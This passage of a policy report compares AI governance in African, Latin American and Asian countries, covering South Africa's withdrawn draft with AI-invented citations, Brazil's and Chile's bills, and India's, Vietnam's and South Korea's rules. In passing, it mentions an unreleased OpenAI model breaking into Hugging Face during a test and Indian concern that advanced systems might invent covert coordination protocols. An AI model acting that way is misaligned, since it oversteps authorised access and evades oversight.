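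Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, and it is the only country whose statements did not score high on development. Some of this caution comes from human rights work. Segun and colleagues report that Morocco's National Human Rights Council called for "Human Rights by Design", meaning that developers should build protections for citizens into AI systems from the start. They also report that a scientific committee was to help put the council's recommendations into practice.

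Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire put adoption first. Senegal makes AI part of its national development plan, and Côte d'Ivoire scored low on safety in both its strategy and its statements. Iluobe and Selvan rated both countries' strategies "substantive", so these governments have planned adoption in some detail while giving safety little space.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The draft included a principle of intergenerational equity, under which AI should serve future generations as well as the present one. Two weeks later, the news outlet News24 revealed that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist.

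The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. The draft contained as many as six references invented by AI, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), and the department suspended two officials while it investigated. Malatsi said "This failure is not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal withdrawal appeared in a government gazette dated 12 June. Whitehead (2026) took the headline "We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography" from Malatsi's later explanation.

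The department planned to send a new draft to Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. By the end of October, publication had slipped to March 2027 at the earliest, as Whitehead reported in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. By then, committee members were considering a dedicated AI law.

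The invented references will therefore have delayed South Africa by at least eleven months. They also make African strategies harder to count. The World Bank left South Africa off its map of economies with a national AI strategy (Whitehead, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*), but Iluobe and Selvan include it among their thirteen countries. They do not say which South African document they scored, so the South African row of the table may describe a policy the government has abandoned.

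Importers are not unusually careless. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI fabrications embarrassed governments. The episode is still a good example of an everyday malfunction that laboratories' safety frameworks leave out. The damage was modest because journalists checked the references and the minister acted on their findings.

### An African risk profile

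Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners from Africa, describe AI risks on the continent. They use the same three categories as Bengio and colleagues, so their account is easy to compare with the laboratories' lists.

Their examples of malicious use are mostly political. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. Police in Uganda said facial recognition had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the government would use the cameras against its critics.

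Among malfunctions, Segun and colleagues stress those of models trained mainly on American and European data. They add that a power cut can shut down a diagnostic tool while a clinic is using it, a problem that a developer might not think to test for.

Among systemic risks, Segun and colleagues focus most on job losses. Several English-speaking African countries have industries built on answering calls and processing documents for foreign companies, and Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association. AI could take over much of this work. Segun and colleagues also worry about water for data centres and about discarded hardware, since only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on electronic waste.

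The evidence varies in quality. For instance, Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but Segun and colleagues do not say how many involved AI.

They do use the phrase "loss of control" in a heading on military AI, but they mean losing control of the technology to other people. Their examples are armed groups that hijack AI-enabled weapons and private military contractors that use AI without oversight. The laboratories use the phrase for scenarios in which people lose control to the AI system itself.

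### What the 26.8% figure measures

Segun and colleagues report that 11 of the 41 African countries assessed (26.8%) showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries. Africa's average score in this category was the lowest of any region.

A country counted if there was evidence of a government framework, government action or work by a non-state group. Only Kenya had evidence of all three. One charity's project could be enough, so 26.8% is a generous estimate of the share of governments that were active. The figure is also old, since the index covers November 2021 to November 2023, before the AU adopted its strategy and before most of the national strategies that Iluobe and Selvan scored.

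The figure may also understate how well African states can handle near-term harms. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Where states enforce these laws, they address some of the harms that African strategies stress most, such as privacy violations and online fraud.

Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

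- **Human rights:** governments should base AI policy on the rights of the people most vulnerable to harm.
- **A safety institute:** an African body would test local models and study risks on the continent. With enough computing power, it could evaluate frontier models too.
- **Public education:** schools, universities and campaigns would teach people how AI works and how to recognise false content.
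- **Early warning:** a monitoring system would detect deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with tests of its accuracy in at least 25 African languages.
- **An annual AU forum:** member states would share evidence, publish a yearly report and negotiate together with global technology companies.

The safety institute and the forum could help with dangers from frontier models as well as local harms. The forum's bargaining role may matter most, because a company can more easily ignore one small market than 55 states acting together. The early-warning system would be harder to build because it would have to recognise false content in languages where AI models are weak. A government could also use the same monitoring against its opponents.

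### What each agenda leaves out

Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, thinks the global safety agenda overlooks many of the harms AI causes in Africa. She accepts that deception, weapons and loss of control deserve attention, but argues that safety institutes measure what a model can do, while many African harms depend on who deploys it and where. A model could therefore pass every frontier evaluation and still cause these harms. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and welfare systems that offer no appeal.

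Orembo's argument also applies to remedies such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments, which work when journalists, courts and regulators can act on what a company discloses. Where those institutions are weak, the same report may change nothing. South Africa's draft policy partly supports this view, because a working press reported on its bad bibliography and the draft was withdrawn within days.

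But the global agenda does include some of the harms Orembo describes. One of her most alarming examples, machine translation that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", comes from the UN's own scientific panel. Her criticism applies better to the tests that can delay a model's release, which seldom cover the languages and settings where such mistranslations happen.

Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments also have a blind spot, which is structural risk. Their criticism is compatible with Orembo's, and both object to dependence. Orembo complains that African states must rely on safety evidence from elsewhere, while Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency", in which foreign rules shape African AI without reflecting African needs.

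Both criticisms can miss harms that governments cause. Orembo includes digital identity schemes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse among these harms, and Segun and colleagues describe police surveillance. A government that runs such a system has little reason to discuss it at length in a national strategy, so strategies are weaker evidence about surveillance than about jobs or disinformation.

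The main disagreement is about how much attention African governments should give to loss of control. They can do little to make a frontier model safer, so they might reasonably assign their scarce staff to fraud and faulty medical tools. Iluobe and Selvan argue, however, that structural risks need international agreements, and that other countries are writing the rules now. On that view, an African government can take loss of control seriously without its own laboratory, as long as it has officials who understand the subject well enough to negotiate.

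## What Latin American strategies and bills put first

Latin American governments worry about many of the same near-term harms as African ones, but they have gone further towards binding law. Peru enacted an AI law in 2023, and the legislatures of Brazil and Chile have each passed an AI bill in one house. All three texts focus on what happens to people when governments and companies use AI to watch, score or select them.

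### The Santiago Declaration and its successors

In October 2023, about twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration at a summit that Chile organised with UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and CAF (a regional development bank). They agreed to promote AI that respects human rights and to work towards a regional AI council. The declaration builds on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's member states adopted in November 2021.

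UNESCO's recommendation starts from human dignity and opposes mass surveillance and social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. It came out a year before ChatGPT, which helps explain why its drafters had less reason to think about general-purpose models than about cameras and scoring systems. This approach probably appealed to Latin America because Argentina, Brazil and Chile all had military governments within living memory. State surveillance is a more familiar danger there than a model that escapes human control.

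The declaration doesn't sort AI systems into tiers of risk, so a regulator can't use it to decide which systems to ban or test. Governments signed further declarations in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024 and in Montevideo, Uruguay, that October, but these aren't legally binding either, so any legal duties have to come from national legislation.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, has been close to a final vote for two years. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 with four senators against (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A committee of the Chamber of Deputies held twelve hearings on it between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação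 da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). This section describes the Senate's version, which the Chamber may still change.

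The fullest account of that version comes from supporters of the bill. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) wrote *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* for Data Privacy Brasil, a group that helped draft the original and campaigned for its approval. They analysed the text that a Senate committee approved five days before the final vote, when the Senate reworded only one article.

The bill has three risk tiers. It would ban uses that pose "excessive" risk, including autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state, the production of child abuse images, and AI that induces people to harm themselves or others. The high-risk tier covers uses such as hiring, university admissions, welfare eligibility, medical diagnosis and border control. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. Developers, or the organisations that use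 their systems, would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Low-risk systems would carry lighter duties, but people would still have a right to know they are dealing with AI.

The first draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), was more lenient on predicting whether a person will commit a crime. It treated this as high-risk, whereas the Senate's version would ban predictions based on personality or past behaviour. But the draft was stricter in requiring a preliminary risk assessment for every system, which the Senate made optional. It also listed credit scoring as high-risk, which Zanatta and Rielli's list of high-risk uses in the later text does not include.

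The Senate's text would require developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to document tests for foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the training data. Zanatta and Rielli report that the bill defines systemic risk as potential significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights. This is a third meaning of the phrase, different from those used by Bengio and colleagues and by the EU.

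A Brazilian regulator could read severe risk into this definition, since a pandemic would affect the right to life. But the definition contains no casualty figure or list of dangerous capabilities, so nothing would oblige the regulator to read it that way. Autonomous weapons are the only severe risk the bill clearly names. Zanatta and Rielli come closest to chemical weapons when they give, as an example of a banned system, an app that helps teenagers make intoxicating substances from cleaning products.

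The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, although data protection, consumer and environmental laws still apply. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Laboratories worried about automated AI research see much of the danger in this period before release.

In 2024, Brazil's Senate replaced its plan for a single AI regulator with a network called the SIA, in which existing regulators for telecoms, medicines, aviation and banking would each oversee AI in their own sector. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate them, according to Vilela. The government has proposed a companion bill to create the network, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported. Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) or 2% of a corporate group's gross revenue, according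 to the company Brownpipe. A R$50 million fine is small for a frontier developer, and Brazil might not be able to collect it from a company abroad.

Until Congress acts, companies face narrower rules. Startupi describes the electoral court's requirements for the 2026 campaign as immediate and severe. A separate bill on AI consumers' rights passed a Chamber committee in June 2026. It covers human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

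Brazil's national AI plan for 2024–2028 puts far more money into building AI than into supervising it. The plan commits about $4.25 billion, including money for a supercomputer and for models trained in Portuguese. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% goes to oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million over the whole plan for a supervision system that would involve regulators in every major sector.

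### Chile and Peru

Chile's bill, number 15869-19, combines a 2023 proposal by deputies with one that the government introduced in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill has four tiers of risk, from unacceptable to "no evident risk", and providers would classify their own systems. Like Brazil's, it bases most duties on how AI is used rather than on what a model can do.

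Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 mainly promotes AI and sets out general principles. The government set out the detailed duties in a regulation issued in September 2025. The regulation prohibits some uses of AI and requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as hiring and access to social programmes. It took effect in January 2026, with deadlines that vary by sector.

The table sorts the main provisions by the three categories that Bengio and colleagues use.

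| | Brazil (Senate's text) | Chile (Chamber's text) | Peru (law and regulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None yet | None yet | Binding, phased in |
| Malicious use | Bans on harmful manipulation and child abuse images | Ban on harmful manipulation | Ban on deceptive manipulation |
| Malfunction | Most of the duties | Most of the duties | Most of the duties |
| Systemic risk | Some, such as payment for copyright holders | Little | Little |
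| Severe risk | Autonomous weapons | Absent | Autonomous lethal systems in civilian use |

All three texts restrict state surveillance, though it fits none of the rows well. A police officer who uses facial recognition may have no malicious aim, and the software may work as its maker intended.

### Faces, scores and jobs

The best-documented surveillance case comes from Buenos Aires, where police used facial recognition to find fugitives. In 2022, experts examining the system under a court order found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. In Brazil, a facial recognition error during Carnaval led to a false accusation against a woman.

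Brazil's bill would ban live facial recognition in public places but allow it for several purposes, including carrying out arrest warrants and recapturing escaped defendants. The first draft had neither exception. A system like the one in Buenos Aires could therefore be lawful in Brazil as long as the police searched only for people on the list. Someone would have to inspect the records to know whether they did. Data Privacy Brasil opposed these systems throughout 2024.

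Brazil's national AI bill emphasizes rights, but many local politicians want more surveillance. Bocchini (2026) reports in *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* that a Brazilian racial justice group counted 183 AI proposals in five state assemblies between 2023 and 2025. The group found that the proposals focused far more on control and surveillance than on subjects such as education.

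Discrimination in public services is harder to see than a wrongful arrest. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas, the auditing organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's study, examined a system that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The system combined 280 facts about each child and family to produce monthly lists for child-welfare offices. The score estimated the chance that the state would separate a child from their family, because that was the outcome the model could predict best, but staff understood it as the child's risk of harm. A child in danger whom the agency had never noticed could easily get a low score.

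The system's headline accuracy figure was 0.94 out of 1. This measures how well a model ranks cases, and it can look impressive when nearly every case is easy to rule out. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families. The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores and caught 73% of the separations. At these rates, about 300 children in a group of 100,000 would be separated. The system would miss around 80 of them and flag nearly 4,800 children who would never be separated.

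The developers had deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model, but Indigenous children still received higher scores than other children. Leaving it out mainly made the disparity harder to monitor. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had excluded from the training data.

The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Brazil's bill would probably class such a system as high-risk and require an impact assessment. But the developer or user could choose the method, and later regulations would set when a regulator could see the result.

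Labour protections have met more resistance. An earlier version of Brazil's bill addressed mass layoffs and gave workers a part in writing impact assessments. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the Senate's rapporteur, who was responsible for the text, removed both provisions at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. He later rejected an amendment to remove the remaining protections for workers. The bill still classes AI used to hire, dismiss or assess employees as high-risk, so it protects workers more against unfair treatment by algorithms than against the elimination of their jobs.

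Musicians and actors, including Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres, were more successful when they asked senators for rules on attribution and fair pay. The bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders. Most laboratories' safety frameworks do not cover copyright.

### Languages, water and power

Spanish and Portuguese are large languages, and models handle them far better than Hausa or Kiswahili. Galdon Clavell and Magaard still worry that models which speak these languages learned mostly from English and Chinese text. They quote a saying from researchers in the region: "even when the AI speaks Spanish, it thinks in English." This could plausibly explain why a model might misread local idioms or institutions, but they offer no test of the effect.

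Indigenous languages are worse off. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, has built a translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. It also leads Latam-GPT, an open model that institutions in fifteen countries are developing. These projects may help with translation and public services, but a small regional model can't fix the safeguards in the imported models most people use.

Data centres cause a different kind of dispute, because the harm is local even when the customers are abroad. In February 2024, an environmental court in Santiago partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre in Cerrillos and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google later said it would reapply with air cooling, which uses much less water. In Uruguay, residents protested against another Google project during a severe drought in 2023. In Brazil, the Anacé,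 an Indigenous people in the state of Ceará, have objected to a large data centre planned for TikTok, partly because of its demand for water and power.

A data center needs a permit, a water supply and a grid connection, so local courts and agencies can force changes before it opens. Governments lack this leverage over a foreign model.

### How few systems anyone has checked

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a count of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, 60% of them designed in the past four years. They found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

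These two numbers do not form a meaningful ratio, because the first covers one region and includes systems that may no longer be running, while the second covers most of the world's population. It is also unclear what the second number should include. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has published summaries of more than a dozen collaborative assessments, and Eticas has carried out thirteen light assessments in Africa and Asia. Adding both would take the total above twenty. For Latin America alone, Galdon Clavell and Magaard identify only three independent examinations whose findings became public: the one in Buenos Aires, one of a system in Argentina that predicted teenage pregnancies, and one of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate.

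In its audit of Robot Laura, Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system flagged, the warning was correct for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women. The system also underestimated the danger most often for younger women. A hospital can respond by warning its staff or adjusting the alert threshold. However, the figures for each age group may be imprecise because the records came from only one hospital.

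Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors, so they stand to benefit from their main recommendation that development banks and foundations make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Still, even a much more generous count would leave most of the 234 systems unexamined. They also explain persuasively that every audit they carried out happened because a funder chose to pay for it, not because a law required it.

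### Where the GDP figures come from

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that Latin America takes on AI's decisions faster than it gains AI's economic value. They cite a projection that AI will contribute 5.4% of the region's GDP by 2030, against 14.5% in North America. They take these figures from a 2025 paper that Galdon Clavell wrote for the UN Development Programme, but the figures are older and seem to come from PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017). The same percentages appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Annual Report 2025*, which credits PwC among its sources.

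PwC's figures are therefore a forecast from five years before ChatGPT. PwC expected smaller gains in developing countries because it thought they would adopt AI much more slowly. This is in tension with Galdon Clavell and Magaard's argument, because they also maintain that deployment in these countries now matches, and in some sectors exceeds, deployment in some richer ones. If they are right, PwC's reason for the low figure has weakened.

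A newer projection is far more hopeful. In January 2026, the World Economic Forum published *Latin America in the Intelligent Age* with the consultancy McKinsey, whose *From potential to productivity* estimates that AI could raise the region's productivity by 1.9% to 2.3% a year and add $1.1 trillion to $1.7 trillion in annual economic value. By comparison, PwC's 5.4% was worth about $0.5 trillion. The studies do not measure quite the same thing, and both firms advise companies on adopting AI. The gap between their estimates is a good reason not to base policy on either.

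### Would strict rules drive investment away?

The main objection to Brazil's bill stems from hopes for growth. Senator Marcos Rogério argued that its labour provisions would create excessive bureaucracy and could hinder adoption. Jornal Empresas & Negócios warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable might make them less predictable. Brasil de Fato blamed the failure of an earlier committee vote on lobbying by technology companies and industry, and on resistance from the right. The federal government has sought a middle position. At a Senate debate in August 2026, its representatives and outside experts called for rules that protect journalism and copyright without preventing innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

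Zanatta and Rielli reply that a tiered law puts heavy duties only on risky uses and can put lighter ones on small firms. Businesses are also less united than the objection suggests. The bill's rapporteur named the banking federation Febraban and São Paulo's industry federation among its supporters. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of a specific law itself creates legal uncertainty, which two years of postponed votes have presumably prolonged.

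Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, warned that lighter rules for small firms could let large companies avoid stricter duties during development by leaving high-risk products to start-ups and buying them later.

Nobody can yet measure how the bill would affect investment, because it has never been in force. The greater risk may be that its costs fall on the wrong companies. A Brazilian hospital or bank that uses an imported model has a local address, licence and regulator, but the model's developer may have little presence in the country beyond its customers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a similar concern about countries that adopt European rules without Europe's capacity to enforce them. If Brazil can make only local firms comply, they will pay to assess risks that they did not create and often cannot fix.

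## What Asian strategies and laws put first

Asian importers, a group that excludes China because it is a producer, have chosen very different rules. Vietnam and South Korea have binding AI laws in force. India has decided it does not need one yet, while Singapore and Japan rely mostly on guidance and help plan frontier safety research.

### ASEAN's voluntary guides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc that includes Vietnam and Singapore, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. Both offer voluntary guidance to governments and to companies that develop or use AI.

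ASEAN's supplement covers six risks: mistakes and users' habit of treating chatbots as people; disinformation; deepfakes, impersonation and fraud; copyright; privacy; and bias. The six do not include biological weapons or escape from human control, although ASEAN does encourage research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

Okolo and Raji cite ASEAN's framework and the African Union's strategy as signs that regions outside the West are starting to set their own terms. ASEAN's framework is voluntary, which was probably the most that such a varied group of states would accept. At least one member, Vietnam, wants more, and in August 2026 its deputy prime minister urged the bloc to develop principles for the use of AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026).

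### India's six classes of risk

In November 2025, India's IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by a committee it had appointed in July. The guidelines propose to regulate applications of AI through existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance, and to leave the underlying technology unregulated. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

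The committee lists six classes of risk, starting with malicious use, for which its first example is deepfakes. Bias and a lack of transparency come next. The fourth class, "systemic risks", means disruption to the supply of AI through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. This is another meaning of the phrase, and it suits an importer, since some foreign users lost access to US models in 2026. The last two classes are loss of control and threats to national security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. The list does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

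India therefore takes loss of control more seriously than the African and Latin American documents do. The committee warned that advanced systems might invent covert protocols to coordinate. But most of its remedies are for organisations that use AI. They include human approval at critical decision points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers for systems such as high-speed trading, where people can't react in time. These would help a bank or a power grid contain a faulty system, but would not reveal whether a foreign developer had trained a model with dangerous goals.

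The committee also found risks that a laboratory in California would be unlikely to look for. For example, AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which would help people evade India's law against sex selection. The committee wanted the government to review that law. It also singled out women, because they suffer most from sexual deepfakes, and children, because recommendation algorithms exploit their attention.

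India's test for setting priorities is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, which requires a danger to be both new and severe. According to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, Indian regulators should give priority to "real and present harm" or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. Sex selection easily passes India's test but fails OpenAI's because it is an old practice. A model that might help design a novel pathogen in two years passes OpenAI's test, but would pass India's only if it counted as a threat to life.

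### Safety, inclusion and computing power

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, wrote one of the forewords to the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio and colleagues published before the Delhi summit of February 2026. He wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and called for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data.

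The guidelines help explain what he meant. The committee argued that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so safety is partly a way to spread the benefits. This matters in much of Asia, where Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is probably below 10%, compared with over 50% in some countries. Inclusion also affects safety directly. Developers can't check whether a system treats Indians fairly without representative Indian data, and they can't test safeguards at the scale of India's population without computing power.

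The committee admitted that government officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI they buy or to oversee its use. It proposed training for them, a small AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, and more resources for India's AI Safety Institute. Sectoral regulators would keep the power to enforce the law.

Vaishnaw also spoke approvingly of the laboratories' methods, including evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but India's guidelines don't require any developer to use them. In practice, India supports these methods by taking part in international research and leaves it to foreign companies to apply them.

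Most of the Indian government's effort goes into widening access to computing power and data. The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme, offers start-ups and researchers subsidised use of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The programme had 38,231 of them by the end of August 2025. In February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau still gave a figure of just over 38,000, with a target of 100,000. Over the same period, the Mission's collection of public datasets grew from 1,500 to more than 9,500. The government was also helping four start-ups to build Indian models by covering up to 25% of their computing costs. It provides 60% of that support in return for equity, so it becomes a part-owner of companies it may later have to regulate.

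### Why India has no AI law

The committee concluded that a separate AI law was unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks". Existing statutes cover many harms. Prosecutors can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against people who impersonate others with deepfakes, and the data protection act limits the use of personal data to train models. The IT ministry's top civil servant said, "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*.

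This approach lets regulators act immediately, and a bank's supervisor understands lending better than a new AI agency would. It also avoids a delay like Brazil's, where companies have waited two years for Congress to finish a bill. The committee still expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, and its long-term plan includes new laws for new risks.

The think tank Carnegie India (2024) criticised the Indian government for swinging between hands-off and interventionist positions on AI since 2022, which caused some confusion. In April 2023, the government told parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time the IT ministry published plans for a Digital India Act that would regulate high-risk AI systems.

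Relying on old statutes also leaves gaps, some of which the committee identified. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its term "intermediary" is so broad that it covers cyber cafes. The Act protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but the committee doubted that this protection extends to AI systems that generate content themselves. A patient harmed by a chatbot could struggle to work out whether to sue the hospital, the start-up or the foreign developer.

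Jitin Prasada, a minister of state, defended India's AI guidelines in the upper house of parliament, saying they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*. He cited legal safeguards and public funding for deepfake detection tools. His claim is true only where older laws restrict a use. The guidelines themselves advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary.

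India has written binding rules for the harm it worries about most, deepfakes. By February 2026, it had amended its rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content and shorten the deadlines for removing it. These duties apply to the platforms that carry deepfakes, and the guidelines place no equivalent duty on the developers of the models that made them.

### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The drafters borrowed from the EU and South Korea for safeguards and from Japan for measures to promote the industry, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

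*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government's translation, divides AI systems into three risk tiers. High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, rights, public interests or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Everything else is low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must report any medium or high rating to the science ministry.

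If a hospital in Hanoi uses a chatbot that a local start-up built on an imported model, the law treats the foreign company that made the model as the developer, the start-up as the provider and the hospital as the deployer. Most duties fall on the start-up and the hospital. The developer shares a general responsibility for safety, and after a serious incident it must help to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Serious incidents can include events that only pose a risk of significant harm, such as some near misses.

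Vietnam seems to have limited the developer's duties deliberately. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reports that one draft cut the obligations on general-purpose models and dropped registration and data-localisation requirements for foreign providers. Decree 142 has implemented the law since May 2026. index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* explains that the decree requires providers to classify systems, and models only when they are part of a particular system. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins says providers generally don't have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. A Vietnamese inspector could therefore learn what the chatbot is for and how the start-up manages its risks, but very little about the underlying model.

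The compensation rules also make local organisations pay first. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence part 3*. This helps victims, who can claim from an organisation in their own country, but it leaves the deployer with the harder task of recovering the money from a company abroad.

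The government has published a list of 46 high-risk systems, which took effect on 15 August 2026. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Field | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Vehicles that drive without human oversight, automated traffic signals |
| Ethnicity and religion | 7 | Scoring applications for policy benefits |
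| Education | 3 | Ranking learners, monitoring them with biometric data |
| Healthcare | 2 | Robots that perform or assist in surgery |
| Banking | 2 | Independent credit decisions, large automated transactions |
| Litigation | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in civil cases |

Existing systems in education, healthcare and banking have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and those in other sectors have until 1 March 2027. The list of high-risk systems is concrete and easy for an inspector to use. It also shows how much the government's idea of high risk differs from an AI laboratory's, since two-thirds of the entries concern transport and none is a general-purpose model. The hospital's chatbot is missing too, because both healthcare entries are for surgical robots. It would therefore not need the assessment that high-risk systems must pass before use, though the rules on incidents would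 apply if it gave patients wrong doses.

The law is vague on severe risk. It bans falsified content that could seriously harm national security and bans people from disabling human oversight of an AI system. But its tiers and prohibitions don't mention biological weapons, and it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can evade oversight by itself. It also exempts AI used only for defence, security or cryptographic purposes.

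Dependence gets far more attention, with a whole chapter on national AI sovereignty. The state is to invest in computing power, general-purpose models, and language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages. Important applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure once the prime minister has listed them. This could push hospitals and banks towards open-weight models, which Vietnam can host itself.

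### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to the laboratories' approach. It took effect on 22 January 2026, although the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. Part of the act resembles other importers' laws, setting duties for high-impact uses, such as healthcare and loan decisions, and requiring labels on AI-generated content.

The other part requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of advanced systems throughout the systems' life, whatever people use them for. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including Vietnam, and found that only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide duties of this kind in binding law. The Korean duties apply to "AI business operators", which include both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that deploy them.

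Schwab and colleagues found that most importers define general-purpose AI with a written description or by the type of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate particular models. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, the same as California's, and a system must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people. South Korea's law therefore addresses severe risk through a model's scale and effects rather than a list of dangers such as biological weapons.

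No developer based in South Korea had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by July 2026, so the country's duties for advanced systems can currently apply only to foreign companies. Companies subject to these rules must assess their risks, but they have some freedom in how they do so. Schwab and colleagues report that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. South Korea requires serious incidents to be reported only in particular sectors.

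### Singapore and Japan

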